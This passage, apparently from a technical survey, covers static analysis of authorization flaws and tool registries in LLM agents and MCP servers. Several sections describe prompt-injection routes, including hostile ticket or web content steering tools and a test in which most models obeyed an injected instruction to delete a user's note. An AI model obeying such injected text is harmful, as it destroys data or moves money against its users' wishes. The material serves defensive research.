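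| In a remote service | Depends on what the service checks | Code or a contract from outside the program |
| In a function that always returns true | None | The meaning of the check |

The first two rows account for a fair number of real faults. FLINT's developers collected the vulnerable and repaired versions of 69 web endpoints that had public fixes. FLINT reported definite findings in 61 of the vulnerable versions. When they switched off the control-flow step, so that a valid check counted wherever it appeared, the number fell to 49. In the 12 that FLINT then missed, a check existed but came too late, was on another branch, or could be bypassed if the client chose a different path.

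An analyzer that starts at the tool function will miss a check in the dispatcher and raise a false alarm. Starting at the dispatcher avoids this, but the analyzer has to work out which tools the dispatcher can call. It must also rule out calls that bypass the dispatcher, such as a web page that calls `issue_refund` directly.

Remote services are harder because any check they perform is outside the code being analyzed. The shop's payment provider may well check that a request comes from the shop. But every refund request arrives under the shop's credentials, so the provider can't tell which customer asked for it unless the shop includes that information. An analyzer therefore shouldn't assume that a remote service performs the missing check, though it can't rule this out.

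A check that always passes can be very convincing. *Suspected Until Inspected* describes one in an open-source business-intelligence platform, where users can delete their personal access tokens (credentials that let their programs log in). The faulty pattern would look like this in the shop's agent:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    order = {"id": order_id, "owner": session.customer_id}
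    if not policy.allows(session.customer_id, "refund", order):
        return "refused"
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    return "refund issued"
```

The check runs first, specifies the right action and can block the request. But the program fills in the order's owner from the current session instead of looking it up, so every order appears to belong to whoever makes the request. In the real platform, any user who learned the identifier of another user's token could delete it. A language model asked to find authorization flaws in the code reported none. FLINT found the flaw by tracing the source of each value in the check and establishing that none came from the stored token.

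FLINT found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of the 57 applications it searched, and its developers confirmed each one with a working exploit. Only 40 were classified as having no check. Another 41 had a check on the wrong object, and in 12 the client could choose whose permission the program checked. An analyzer that only looks for whether a check is present would probably miss many of the other 72.

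General-purpose analyzers did badly on the 69 pairs. CodeQL's access-control queries flagged none of the vulnerable versions in the three language groups that the test covered. Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones, so its reports barely depended on whether the developer had fixed the flaw. FLINT flagged 85.2% and 27.2%. It told the two versions apart in 62.8% of pairs, while two general coding agents managed 79.6% and 74.3%. (All of these percentages are averages across repositories.)

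### A list of known guards

Besides the position of a check, the analyzer needs a rule about which actions require which checks. Zhang and colleagues note in their audit of OpenClaw that code with an authorization flaw can look exactly like correct code until someone supplies the intended policy. If `read_ticket` and `issue_refund` both run without a check, nothing in Python determines that this is acceptable for `read_ticket` but not for `issue_refund`.

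The simplest source for the rule is a list of names. *kiff-scan*, a small open-source scanner for Python agents, has one list of consequential operations and another of about 30 common guards, such as `authorize`, `check_permission` and `require_role`. Users can add their own. When a value that the model controls can reach a consequential call, the scanner looks for a guard and states what evidence it found:

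- `decorator`: a recognized guard wraps the function.
- `call_before_sink`: a recognized guard appears before the consequential call.
- `module_hook`: a guard applies to the whole module, which the scanner labels as coarse evidence.
- `call_after_sink`: a guard appears only after the consequential call, so the scanner reports it without giving credit for it.
- `none`: the scanner found no recognized guard on the path it analyzed.

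One of the scanner's test files contains an `issue_refund` tool, which the scanner reports as moving money with no authorization check on the code path. On a real MCP server for managing user accounts on Amazon's cloud, it reported six tools, including `delete_user`. That tool takes an argument called `confirmed`, but the model supplies the value, so it isn't evidence that a person confirmed the deletion.

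The list can cause both false alarms and missed problems. The shop's repaired tool compares the order's owner with the customer directly and calls no function with a recognized name, so *kiff-scan* would probably still report it. But a function called `authorize()` that always returns true clears a finding. "Before" also refers to line order in the file, so the scanner would accept a check inside `if not force:` even though a caller could skip it by setting `force`. The scanner's documentation describes both of these failures.

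Another weakness is that the list mixes different kinds of guard. It includes `validate_jwt`, a common name for a function that authenticates a user by verifying a signed login token, but a logged-in customer may still have no right to somebody else's refund. The scanner also accepts a framework setting that requires human confirmation. It therefore reports the absence of any recognized guard, which is a broader condition than missing authorization.

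When *kiff-scan* flags an action whose safety depends on the current state of the system, it adds a useful warning that an authorization check is necessary but not sufficient. Its documentation gives the example of a second refund issued before the first has settled. The ownership check passes because the right customer is asking about the right order, so only a check against the payment records can block the refund.

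On ten public agent repositories that its developers labeled by hand, the scanner reported 11 findings, all correct, and missed six problems. Its precision was therefore 100% and its recall 65%, though on only 17 labeled problems. It missed all six because the dangerous call was in another file, and the scanner follows up to four calls within a Python file but none into other files.

### Inferring the rule from the rest of the program

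If a program checks ownership before 99 payments but not before the hundredth, the hundredth is suspicious even to someone who has never read the company's policy. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a general method and used it to find hundreds of errors in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. They wrote templates such as "Does security check <Y> protect <X>?", and the analyzer filled in X and Y from the code.

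The analyzer first treats every possible pairing as a rule, then ranks the violations by how consistently the rest of the code follows that rule. If action X occurs n times and check Y comes first in e of them, the score is

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the expected share, usually 0.9. The score rises with the share of cases that follow the rule and, when that share is above p₀, with the number of cases. A person reads the violations from the top of the list and stops when there are too many false alarms.

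Web applications offer another kind of clue because they usually show administrators links that they hide from everyone else. *Static Detection of Access Control Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Sun, Xu and Su, 2011) describes an analyzer that builds one map of the pages an administrator can reach by following links and another for an ordinary user. A page that appears only on the administrator's map is presumably private. The analyzer then works out what the program would send to an ordinary user who typed that page's address directly. If the user would get the same page as the administrator, the check is probably missing.

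One flaw they detected was in AWCM, a system for managing website content. Its page `control/db_backup.php` displayed the whole database. The other pages for administrators loaded a file called `control/common.php`, which blocked anyone who wasn't an administrator. The backup page instead loaded `common.php`, a different file with no check. In the simplified listing below, `dump_database` stands in for the page's own code, and the second version shows the most direct fix.

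```php
// Version 2.1: the loaded file contains no check
include "common.php";
dump_database();

// Repaired: the loaded file stops anyone who is not an administrator
include "control/common.php";
dump_database();
```

In version 2.1, the analyzer classified 46 of the 47 private pages as guarded and reported the backup page, whose flaw is recorded as CVE-2010-1066. Version 2.2 fixed the flaw, and the analyzer classified all 47 pages as guarded. It also distinguished the vulnerable and repaired versions of SCARF, a program for running conferences, where one of four private pages had lacked a check.

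These cases show how much the method of Engler and colleagues depends on the number of examples. The table applies their formula to counts from the programs discussed so far.

| Program | Actions or pages | With a check | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engler and colleagues' example of a well-supported rule | 1,000 | 999 | 10.4 |
| AWCM 2.1 | 47 | 46 | 1.8 |
| SCARF before its fix | 4 | 3 | −1.0 |
| The shop's agent | 1 | 0 | −3.0 |
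| The cloud-account server | 6 | 0 | −7.3 |

The flaws in AWCM and SCARF were both real, but a ranking by z would put SCARF's far down the list. The cloud-account server comes last because none of its tools has a recognized guard. If a developer forgets authorization everywhere, the analyzer has no deviation to find. This is a serious limitation for the many agents that have only a handful of consequential tools.

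The method of Sun and colleagues relies on links between pages rather than on a majority. Across seven applications, two of them in two versions, it found eight vulnerabilities with two false alarms and correctly accepted 119 guarded pages. For one of the eight, the researchers had to tell the analyzer that the page was private, because the program openly linked to it. An agent's tools have no such links. The nearest equivalent may be the list of tools that the scaffold offers to each kind of user. If the shop offered `issue_refund` only to its staff's agent, but the dispatcher would also run it for a customer's agent, an analyzer could treat that difference as a likely fault.

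*RoleCast* identifies likely checks by finding conditions in which one branch is much shorter than the other, because a web application usually stops soon after a check fails but does much more work after one succeeds. It then groups the code by user role, relying on the common practice of putting administrators' pages and ordinary users' pages in different files. Within each group, it identifies the variables that the program usually tests before changing the database, and reports the places where the program changes the database without testing them.

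Son and colleagues used *RoleCast* to find 13 new vulnerabilities in 11 applications, with three false alarms. They could not measure how many flaws it missed, and they excluded database reads because many are meant to be public. *RoleCast* identifies which variables a program tests but not how it tests them, so it would accept a reversed comparison. The shop's three tools share one file, which removes the clue *RoleCast* uses to identify roles.

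As an extra step, FLINT infers missing checks by comparing related endpoints. If at least two of them have a stronger check on the same type of object than the endpoint being analyzed, it investigates why. In a plugin for Mattermost, a workplace chat program, the functions for deleting and editing a comment checked who owned it, but the function for restoring a deleted comment did not. Mattermost has confirmed the flaw. *Suspected Until Inspected* attributes only this one of the 112 vulnerabilities to the extra step, so comparing similar code seems to add little once an analyzer has examined each check properly.

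### Writing the policy down

The remaining option is for the developer to state the rule. A declared policy for the shop's agent could be very short:

| Tool | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | reads a customer's message | the ticket belongs to the current customer |
| `issue_refund` | pays out money | the order belongs to the current customer and has not been refunded |
| `run_report` | runs a command | the current user is a member of staff |

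An analyzer no longer has to infer whether `payments.refund` is sensitive and which check it needs. For each row, it can test whether the required condition dominates the action.

Recent systems that guard agents at run time already use declarations of this kind. *ToolFence* (2026) keeps a reviewed list of each tool's arguments, the kind of effect the tool has, and which arguments need protection. It stores this list separately from the tool descriptions that the model reads, since outsiders may have written those. For a tool that sends money, *ToolFence* fixes the exact value of each protected argument and allows the call once. A static analyzer could use the reviewed list but not the whole policy, because an isolated model writes part of the policy after each user request arrives.

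Writing a policy takes work, and people leave things out. Son and colleagues observed in 2011 that the overwhelming majority of web applications had no written authorization policy. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing rules about agents' tool calls, acknowledges that its monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy. If the shop's policy omitted "has not been refunded", an analyzer could correctly conclude that `issue_refund` followed the policy even though the tool would pay the same refund twice.

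*Agenra* also relies on tools having only the effects that their developers declare, which static analysis can help check. For example, *kiff-scan* reports a tool that is labeled as read-only if its code calls `delete_table()`. An analyzer can therefore compare a written policy with the code, and a mismatch is useful evidence even when nobody is sure which of the two is wrong.

### One login and many callers

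A guard can run at the right moment and still authorize the wrong caller. Suppose the shop moves its tools to an MCP server. An employee logs in to the payment system in the morning, and the server keeps that login all day. Refund requests from any other program that can reach the server will also go through under the employee's login. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. Its examples include servers that log in to Slack or Amazon's cloud once, at startup, and then use that access for every caller.

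MCPAuthChecker, an analyzer built on CodeQL, first finds the tools. Developers register tools with an MCP server in many ways, and the analyzer recognizes seven patterns, including decorators, calls that add a function to a list, and tools that the server lists only at runtime. It then follows the calls from each tool's function, matching the arguments at each call to the parameters of the called function.

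MCPAuthChecker looks for authorization along these paths and records what form it takes, whether it happens once at startup or on every call, and whether it depends on the caller. It also identifies what the tool can do, such as running commands, changing files or using the network. If MCPAuthChecker finds authorization on a path but can't determine whether it applies to each call, it starts the server and calls the tool. It treats a successful call as evidence that the tool works under the existing login.

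The published algorithm collects every function that a tool can reach. This is the right way to find consequential actions, but a reachable check may come too late or run on only one branch. Huang and colleagues describe their analysis as path-sensitive, yet they don't set out a test for dominance. For the live test to show that a server fails to distinguish two callers, one caller should log in and a different one should then try the tool, but the description doesn't mention a second caller.

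The researchers checked the analyzer by hand on 100 projects. Its recall for detecting authorization was 92.3% for Python and 90.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript. They attribute the misses to the variety of ways developers implement authorization, so these figures seem to measure how often the analyzer recognized authorization that was present. If so, each miss could make a tool with authorization look as if it had none, and the figures would not measure the share of flaws the analyzer finds.

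The paper's main result is that 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) have insecure authorization. However, its detailed table lists only 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 with no stated result. Of the 5,400 servers that the table does classify, 52.7% are insecure. The paper appears to use both denominators, since its figure of 52% for developer tools matches the smaller one.

The table also divides the insecure servers into three classes:

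| Class | Meaning | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| AuthNone | no authorization check | 1,279 |
| AuthCache | one check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
| AuthRuntime | checks while running that are partial or depend on shared memory | 1,639 |

These add up to 3,160, 314 more than the number of insecure servers, so some servers must be in more than one class. The figure closest to "no authorization check" is 1,279, or about 24% of the classified servers.

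Whether all of these servers are dangerous depends on who can reach them. MCPAuthChecker tests servers through a proxy that also works with servers designed to run as a local process on one person's computer. There, the owner may want the server to reuse their login. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker can send requests to the server remotely, but the source code alone often doesn't show whether that is possible. In a separate check of 87 popular MCP projects, they found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

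### Can the code settle whether a stored login is safe?

Huang and colleagues argue that when a server stores an authorization decision, nobody can determine from the structure of the code alone whether a later call is properly authorized. The stored value changes while the server runs, and a check that reads it looks the same whoever logged in. This is a good reason for live tests, but it doesn't apply to every design. Here is a simple server that stores a login:

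```python
logged_in = False    # the login function sets this to True

def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    if not logged_in:
        return "refused"
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    return "refund issued"
```

Every path to the payment passes through the check, and the check can block it. But `logged_in` is a single value for the whole server, and the condition doesn't test who the current caller is. An analyzer that traces where each value comes from, as FLINT does, could detect this without running the code. If the server has more than one caller, the design is unsafe whatever value the variable holds.

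Some safe designs are also visible in the source. To prevent the problem, Huang and colleagues recommend that a server create a separate session for each connection and look it up on every call. An analyzer would have to establish that the lookup uses the current connection's identifier, that the model can't choose this identifier, and that only the login function can create a session. The evidence for all three can be in the server's own code. The analyzer can't predict whether a session will exist when a call is made, but it doesn't need to, because the call fails if the session is missing.

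Their argument is stronger when the decision depends on something outside the source, such as a shared database of sessions, a login library whose code is unavailable, or a setting that an administrator can change. An analyzer can then confirm that the server requests a decision on every call, but not that the decision is correct.

The sample code for the recommended design contains a fault that an analyzer could find. When a program connects, the server reads a stored access token and the name of the client it belongs to from a file. It refuses the connection if that name differs from `client_name`, a value it receives as the connection opens. If the connecting program supplies `client_name`, as the code suggests, any program that gives the expected name will receive a session with the stored token. This is the same kind of mistake as letting the model fill in `customer_id`. The sample also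 lets the session call any tool, so `issue_refund` would still need its own check that the order belongs to the customer.

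## Can an analyzer follow a tool call that is chosen at run time?

An analyzer can look for tainted arguments and missing guards only if it can work out which functions the model is able to call. In the shop's agent, that depends on the dispatcher:

```python
result = TOOLS[reply.tool_name](**json.loads(reply.arguments))
```

Most calls in a program name the function they run. If `handle` contained the line `issue_refund(1182, 40)`, an analyzer could draw an arrow from `handle` to `issue_refund`. The dispatcher instead looks up the function in a dictionary, using a key that doesn't exist until the model replies. An analyzer that needs a function's name before the parentheses draws no arrow, so all three tools appear to have no caller.

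Some analyzers miss a function call made through a lookup table even when the key is written in the source code. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) tested the call graphs of Joern, an open-source analyzer, on 27 small Python modules written for the purpose. One module called `table['h']()`, and neither of the two Joern releases in the test linked that call to the function it runs.

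One missing arrow can make all the code behind it seem unreachable. The same researchers ran asciinema, a program for recording terminal sessions, and compared the run with Joern's graph. According to the graph, the program could never reach 123 of its 134 functions, but 113 of those 123 ran. Asciinema picks a command much as an agent picks a tool. It stores a class as a value, and a later line calls whatever class is stored there. Adding three arrows at that point and one elsewhere made 50 of the 113 functions reachable in the graph. Five security warnings from Semgrep were in functions that the graph showed as unreachable, and all five functions ran, so a team that used the graph to discard warnings about dead code would have discarded these warnings too. The researchers had picked programs on which Joern disagreed with a hand-built graph, so the numbers don't describe Python programs in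 general.

### Covering every choice

The analyzer can assume that the model may call any tool in the registry, on any turn of the loop, with any arguments that the tool's schema allows, or any arguments at all if nothing enforces the schema. It then replaces the one call it can't resolve with arrows from the dispatcher to every function in the registry. For the shop's agent that means three arrows. The methods for finding tainted paths and missing guards then work as they would on ordinary calls.

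An analyzer can assume that an agent may call any tool in its registry. A similar assumption would be crude for most programs, but it is close to the truth for an agent, because the developer built the registry so that the model could choose freely. The model's usual choices don't narrow the set, since a hostile ticket can change them. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption and includes every call the program permits, because the code doesn't determine which ones the model will make.

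The hard part is recovering R. If the analyzer's version, R′, omits a function that is in R, the analyzer never examines that function as a tool and doesn't report its faults. If R′ includes a function that isn't in R, the worst result is a false alarm about something the model can't call. Functions of this second kind do exist. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a classification of bugs, includes 19 reports of faulty registration or discovery, in which tools existed in the code but were missing, duplicated or unusable for clients. Analyzers should still be designed to include too many functions in R′ rather than too few.

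### Registrations that name the function

How hard it is to recover the registry depends on how the developer wrote it. Hou and colleagues read 200 MCP servers by hand and sorted them by how they expose their tools:

| How the server exposes its tools | Python | JavaScript or TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Declares the tool together with its function | 54 | 30 |
| Calls a registration function | 1 | 14 |
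| Handles the protocol's "list" and "call" requests itself | 13 | 44 |
| Custom code, a mixture, or no recognized pattern | 32 | 12 |

Decorators are the easiest form:

```python
@server.tool()
def issue_refund(order_id, amount): ...
```

The label, the function and its parameters are all in one place, so the analyzer needs only a rule that this decorator marks a tool. Without that rule, the function again appears to have no caller, because the call is inside the framework's own code. Someone has to write such rules for each framework, and Cui's analyzer has them for seven.

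A registration call also names the function, though often in a different file from its definition:

```python
server.add_tool(issue_refund, name="refund")
```

The name the model uses can differ from the function's name, as it does here. If the program passes a variable instead, perhaps while looping over a list of functions, the analyzer has to trace the variable to find what it holds.

Other programs branch on the name:

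```python
if name == "issue_refund":
    return issue_refund(**arguments)
```

An ordinary call graph can handle this because the function's name appears in the call. Keeping the tools apart is harder. They all receive their data through the same `arguments` variable, so an imprecise analysis will connect one tool's input to another tool's sink. MCP-BiFlow, the analyzer by Hou and colleagues, avoids this by following each tool's data only within that tool's branch.

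### Lookup tables and reflection

The shop's agent uses a lookup table. When the developer writes out the whole dictionary, as in `TOOLS = {...}`, the analyzer can ignore the key and take every value. But many programs fill the table piece by piece:

```python
TOOLS["issue_refund"] = issue_refund
```

Other lines may add entries with `TOOLS.update(...)`, or a helper function may build the table and return it. The analyzer has to find every such place, because any it misses leaves tools out of R′.

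General-purpose call graphs were not designed to follow a tool call chosen at run time. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) treats the dictionary lookup `x["key"]` as if it were the attribute `x.key`. That works when the key appears in the source, but the shop's dispatcher has no such key. An analyzer made for agents can recognize the table as a tool registry and include every tool in it as a possible target of the call.

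With reflection, a program finds a function by building its name as text:

```python
getattr(self, f"handle_{name}")(**arguments)
```

Python's built-in `getattr` function fetches an object's attribute, such as a method, by name. If the name always starts with `handle_`, an analyzer can treat every method with that prefix, including inherited ones, as a possible target. MCP-BiFlow can resolve this pattern, but PyCG ignores the effects of `getattr`.

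Without a prefix, there are more possible targets. If the program calls `getattr(shop_tools, name)(**arguments)` and never checks `name` against a list, the model can call anything in the `shop_tools` module. That includes a `delete_test_orders` function written for a test, and any function that the module imported for its own use. An analyzer that adds all of these to R′ will produce a long but correct report, because the developer has accidentally made them tools.

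Reflection poses a similar problem for static analysis of Java. Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju (2017), in *Challenges for static analysis of Java reflection*, found that reflection was too important to ignore in 78% of the Java projects they examined. They concluded that analyzers have to resolve it with unsound assumptions, which hold for most programs but can cause the analyzer to miss calls. In slides on the study, the research group, CWI SWAT (2017), put the reach of the analyzers' known limitations at between 4% and 54%. The group also advised programmers to avoid looping over collections of reflective objects, which an agent that builds its registry by reflection tends to do.

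Analyzers do no better on Python. Measured against hand-built call graphs of real packages, PyCG had a precision of about 99.2% and a recall of about 69.9%, so nearly all the calls it found were real, but it missed almost a third of the calls in the hand-built graphs. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a later comparison with recorded runs of 39 projects, in which PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the calls that took place. Most of the missing calls were on built-in types such as lists and would rarely involve a tool.

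Newer general tools have made little progress on the original tests. *CPyGraph* (2026) presents an analyzer that ties with PyCG on PyCG's own small test programs. Each finds every call in 103 of them. *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph* (Venkatesh, Sunil and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 language models on building call graphs, and PyCG did better than all of them. GPT-4o was among the strongest models in that test, so the result is weak evidence about current models. An analyzer for agents has an easier job than any of these tools because, to recover the registry, it needs to resolve only one kind of call well, not every call in the program.

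### Tools that arrive from outside the code

Some programs read their list of tools from a configuration file:

```python
TOOLS[entry["name"]] = getattr(shop_tools, entry["function"])
```

Here `entry` is one item in a file such as `tools.yaml`. If the file is in the repository, the analyzer can read it and recover the registry exactly. The result holds only for that copy of the file, because whoever runs the agent can add a tool without changing the code. If the file is missing, the analyzer can still treat every function in `shop_tools` as a possible tool, since this line can only fetch functions from there.

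Plugins are separate packages that a program picks up when it starts:

```python
for plugin in entry_points(group="shop.tools"):
    TOOLS[plugin.name] = plugin.load()
```

`entry_points` lists what the installed packages register under a given group name. An analyzer can examine those packages if it has access to them, but it can't examine a package installed after the analysis. Missing code can also make a tool look harmless. Salis and colleagues explain that when PyCG lacks a function's source, its call graph has an edge to the function but none from it. In that graph, a plugin that deletes every order looks the same as one that does nothing.

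With a remote MCP server, the client fetches the list while it runs:

```python
tools = await session.list_tools()
```

When an agent gets its tools from a hosted server, their code is on somebody else's machine, and the list of tools can change from one connection to the next. The client's source contains the server's address, the client's own settings, and perhaps a list of the tool names it accepts. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets a `send_email` tool from a hosted server, with `require_approval` set to "always". An analyzer can record the address and the approval setting without the tool's code.

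A useful check is possible because every call to the server's tools goes through one line of the client, such as `session.call_tool(name, arguments)`. The analyzer can treat that line as a consequential action of unknown kind and test whether a guard dominates it, as it would for the shop's payment. The analyzer can't determine whether the server runs its own check.

### How far to trust a server's labels

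When the code is out of reach, the server's own labels for its tools are a tempting substitute. MCP calls them annotations, and Model Context Protocol lists four hints that describe behaviour:

| Hint | What it claims | If the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | assume that it does change things |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes can destroy, not just add | assume that they can |
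| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | assume that it isn't |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside parties | assume that it does |

The defaults are cautious, and an analyzer can adopt them as they are. Labels that mark a tool as safe are a problem because they may not be trustworthy. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The project decided to call every annotation a hint and to require clients to distrust hints unless they come from trusted servers.

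Even honest labels often carry little information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers in MCP's official registry. The servers set the destructive hint on 65.8% of the tools, but the hint has no meaning for a tool that is also labeled read-only. Only 12.9% of the tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% were labeled destructive.

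The census recorded only what servers declare. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, compared labels with source code in a sample of 1,000 server repositories. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. By their estimate, 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive label nor any confirmation step on the server, and another 20% had only the label. These estimates have wide margins (43 to 88% for the larger group). Among the destructive tools found by their automatic search, about 5.4% had no confirmation step and were labeled read-only or non-destructive.

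A correct label may not help either, because few clients act on it. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 applications and developer kits that connect to MCP servers, and in 39 of them a destructive label did not change how the program handled the call. They also ran a test server whose delete tool had a destructive label and no other protection. Another tool on the server returned text with an injected instruction to delete a note titled "tax records 2025". Four of the five models tested attempted that deletion, 180 times in total, and every attempt succeeded.

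An analyzer can treat a "destructive" label as good evidence, because a developer has little to gain by falsely calling a tool destructive. But a careless or hostile developer would label a destructive tool "read-only", so the analyzer shouldn't clear a tool on that label unless it can compare the label with the code or the user already trusts the server. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients demote or disable a tool once its behaviour departs from its description.

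### When the tool is a shell

Many agents, especially those that write software, have a tool like this:

```python
def run_command(command):
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
```

An analyzer can recover this registry entry perfectly and still show almost nothing about what the agent might do. The developer of `run_report` wanted one kind of report, so a path from `period` to the shell is a fault, and quoting the text fixes it. The developer of `run_command` wanted the model to run whatever it writes, so taint analysis will correctly report the tool every time, but the developer will learn nothing new. The agent can do anything that the program's account on that machine has permission to do, and the source doesn't list those actions.

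A tool of this kind also weakens any conclusion about the other tools. Suppose the shop adds `run_command` after repairing `issue_refund`, and the password for the payment system is on the same machine. The model can now write a command that sends a refund request directly to the payment provider without running the ownership check. An analyzer that still lists the payment as guarded is right about the `issue_refund` function but not about the agent as a whole. Model Context Protocol describes any agent with unrestrained shell access as "one injected instruction away from exfiltration", whether the tool came from a server or was part of the application.

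The analyzer can still check whether a guard comes before the command, such as a person's approval or a sandbox that has no access to the payment password. For a shell tool, this is the only safety check it can make from the source code.

### MCP-BiFlow: matching the announced tool to the code that runs

MCP-BiFlow (Hou et al., May 2026) recovers the tool registry before doing any other analysis. It recognizes 10 ways a server can announce a tool to clients and 16 ways it can route a call to a function. The 16 routing methods fall into four families: protocol handlers, branches on the tool name, lookup tables and reflection.

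The analyzer matches tool announcements to routing code by tool name. An announcement gives the name and a likely function, and the routing code gives the name, the function that will run, and the branch that leads to it. The analyzer uses the function from the routing code when it has both, and the announced function when it finds no routing code for a tool.

It then tracks taint in two directions. On the request side, it looks for paths from a tool's arguments to operations such as shell commands, file access and database queries. On the return side, it looks for outside content, such as a web page that the server has fetched, in the result that the tool sends back. Return paths matter because a hostile ticket enters the shop's agent in this way, through the result of `read_ticket`. For either direction, let F(S) be everything that data from the sources S can influence and B(K) everything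 that can influence the sinks K. The analyzer looks for paths in

I = F(S) ∩ B(K)

and discards those that an effective check blocks. A language model decides only the unclear cases, for example whether an attacker still controls a value after the program has validated it.

Hou and colleagues compared it with four other analyzers on 32 publicly known vulnerabilities in MCP servers:

| Analyzer | Vulnerabilities found, out of 32 |
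|---|---|
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 |
| MCPScan | 11 |
| Snyk Code | 10 |
| Semgrep | 8 |
| CodeQL | 1 |

The test set has no safe servers, so it measures recall but not precision. At least six of the cases were outside MCPScan's intended scope. CodeQL's score reflects its standard queries, which don't treat an MCP tool's arguments as untrusted. The engine seems capable of more, since the authorization analyzer MCPAuthChecker is built on it. In the paper's discussion, one of the two misses is a server that fetches web pages, but the paper's list of results marks that server as found and a different one as missed.

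A separate experiment measured the effect of registry recovery more directly. Of the findings that the researchers had reviewed and confirmed, the full analyzer reported 424. With registry recovery switched off, it reported 287, about a third fewer.

The researchers also ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 repositories. After merging near-duplicates, they had 549 groups of findings in 424 servers. In a first review they rejected 216 of these, most often because the user's input didn't control where a network request went. In a stricter final review they confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, about one in five of the original groups. Hou and colleagues caution against treating this as the tool's precision, because they had tuned the search to miss as little as possible and then confirmed only what met the stricter standard for disclosure.

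Of the 118 paths, 111 allowed an attacker to run code. One of those 111 was in a text editor for agents. When the model used the editor to view a directory, the editor put the directory's path into a shell command after checking only that the path was absolute. An absolute path can still contain shell commands. An analyzer that classified tools by name or description would probably have skipped the editor's "view" command.

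Simpler searches often fail to flag destructive tools. Yao and colleagues used an automatic search that identified these tools by their verbs, labels, descriptions and confirmation code. When they listed every tool in 40 repositories, they found that the search had not flagged 83% of the destructive ones. The figure doesn't separate tools the search never found from tools it found but judged harmless.

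Hou and colleagues acknowledge that MCP-BiFlow can miss tools when a server uses reflection, creates its handlers at run time or wraps them in an unfamiliar framework. An analyzer that looks for missing authorization, which MCP-BiFlow doesn't do, needs the same list of tools and functions before it can begin.

### AgentFlow: which agent can reach which tool

MCP-BiFlow analyzes servers, while AgentFlow, the analyzer by Wang and colleagues, analyzes programs that developers build on agent frameworks. In these programs, much of the registry is in constructor arguments, as in `Agent(tools=[web_search])`. Python treats this as an ordinary call that creates an object, and only the framework's conventions give a model permission to call `web_search`.

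AgentFlow has rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's kit for building agents. It uses these rules to build an agent dependency graph, whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores, and control policies such as approval steps. Three kinds of edges show which parts belong to which agent, where control can pass, and where data can flow.

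The graph can show routes that don't appear in a list of each agent's tools. In the example with the `send_email` tool, a research agent has only a web search tool, but it can hand the conversation to an operations agent that can send email. A hostile web page could therefore lead to an email even though the agent that read the page has no email tool. In the graph, that route passes through the approval policy before reaching `send_email`.

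AgentFlow recovered 314 tools and other capabilities from 60 sampled projects. Two open-source programs for mapping agents recovered fewer: Agent-Wiz found 35 and Agentic Radar found 54, though Agentic Radar failed to run on 29 of the projects. These are counts of what each program reported, so they indicate broader coverage but not whether every entry is correct.

Wang and colleagues then searched 5,399 public projects for risky combinations of a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool. A combination counts as risky if the prompt can influence the agent, control can pass from the agent to the tool, and the agent's data can enter the tool's arguments. They found such combinations in 238 projects. The published query doesn't exclude tools that require approval, although the graph contains the information needed to do so.

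The researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 to be real. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed, but the operation at the end was less dangerous than the analyzer had rated it. Thirteen of these operations only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five were calculators that could evaluate arithmetic but not run general code. So most of the false alarms came from misjudging what a tool does, and very few from misidentifying which tools an agent has.

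A review of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report found nine real risks that AgentFlow had missed. The causes included tools that the program attached while running, custom wrappers around commands, and custom code for coordinating agents. The shop's agent would probably be a problem for the same reason. It uses a dictionary and a loop instead of a framework, so little in it matches AgentFlow's rules.

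## What does a clean report prove, and why do most analyzers give up completeness?

AgentFlow would probably report nothing about the shop's agent, although two of the agent's three tools are faulty. A clean report can mean that a program has no faults, or that the analyzer missed the ones it has. Agent Audit, MCP-BiFlow, TaintP2X and *kiff-scan* all missed some known faults in their developers' own tests, so a clean report from any of them is evidence that a program has no faults, but not proof. A clean report is proof only if the analyzer is sound.

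### Soundness for unguarded actions

For a program P, let V(P) be the set of places in the code where some run of the program can perform a consequential action without first passing a guard that could have refused it. Let R(P) be the set of places that the analyzer reports. The analyzer is sound if

V(P) ⊆ R(P), for every program P that it accepts.

A sound analyzer satisfies V(P) ⊆ R(P), so its recall is 100% on every program. If it reports nothing, R(P) is empty, so V(P) is empty too and the program has no unguarded consequential action. An analyzer that never raises a false alarm satisfies the reverse inclusion, R(P) ⊆ V(P), which means 100% precision.

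The proof depends on the definitions behind V(P). If the list of consequential actions omits `payments.refund`, a sound analyzer will clear the faulty refund tool, and that result will be correct under those definitions. The proof also depends on the analyzer working as designed. *Differentially Testing* (Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2019) compared six analyzers on about 26,000 C programs and found soundness and precision problems in four of them.

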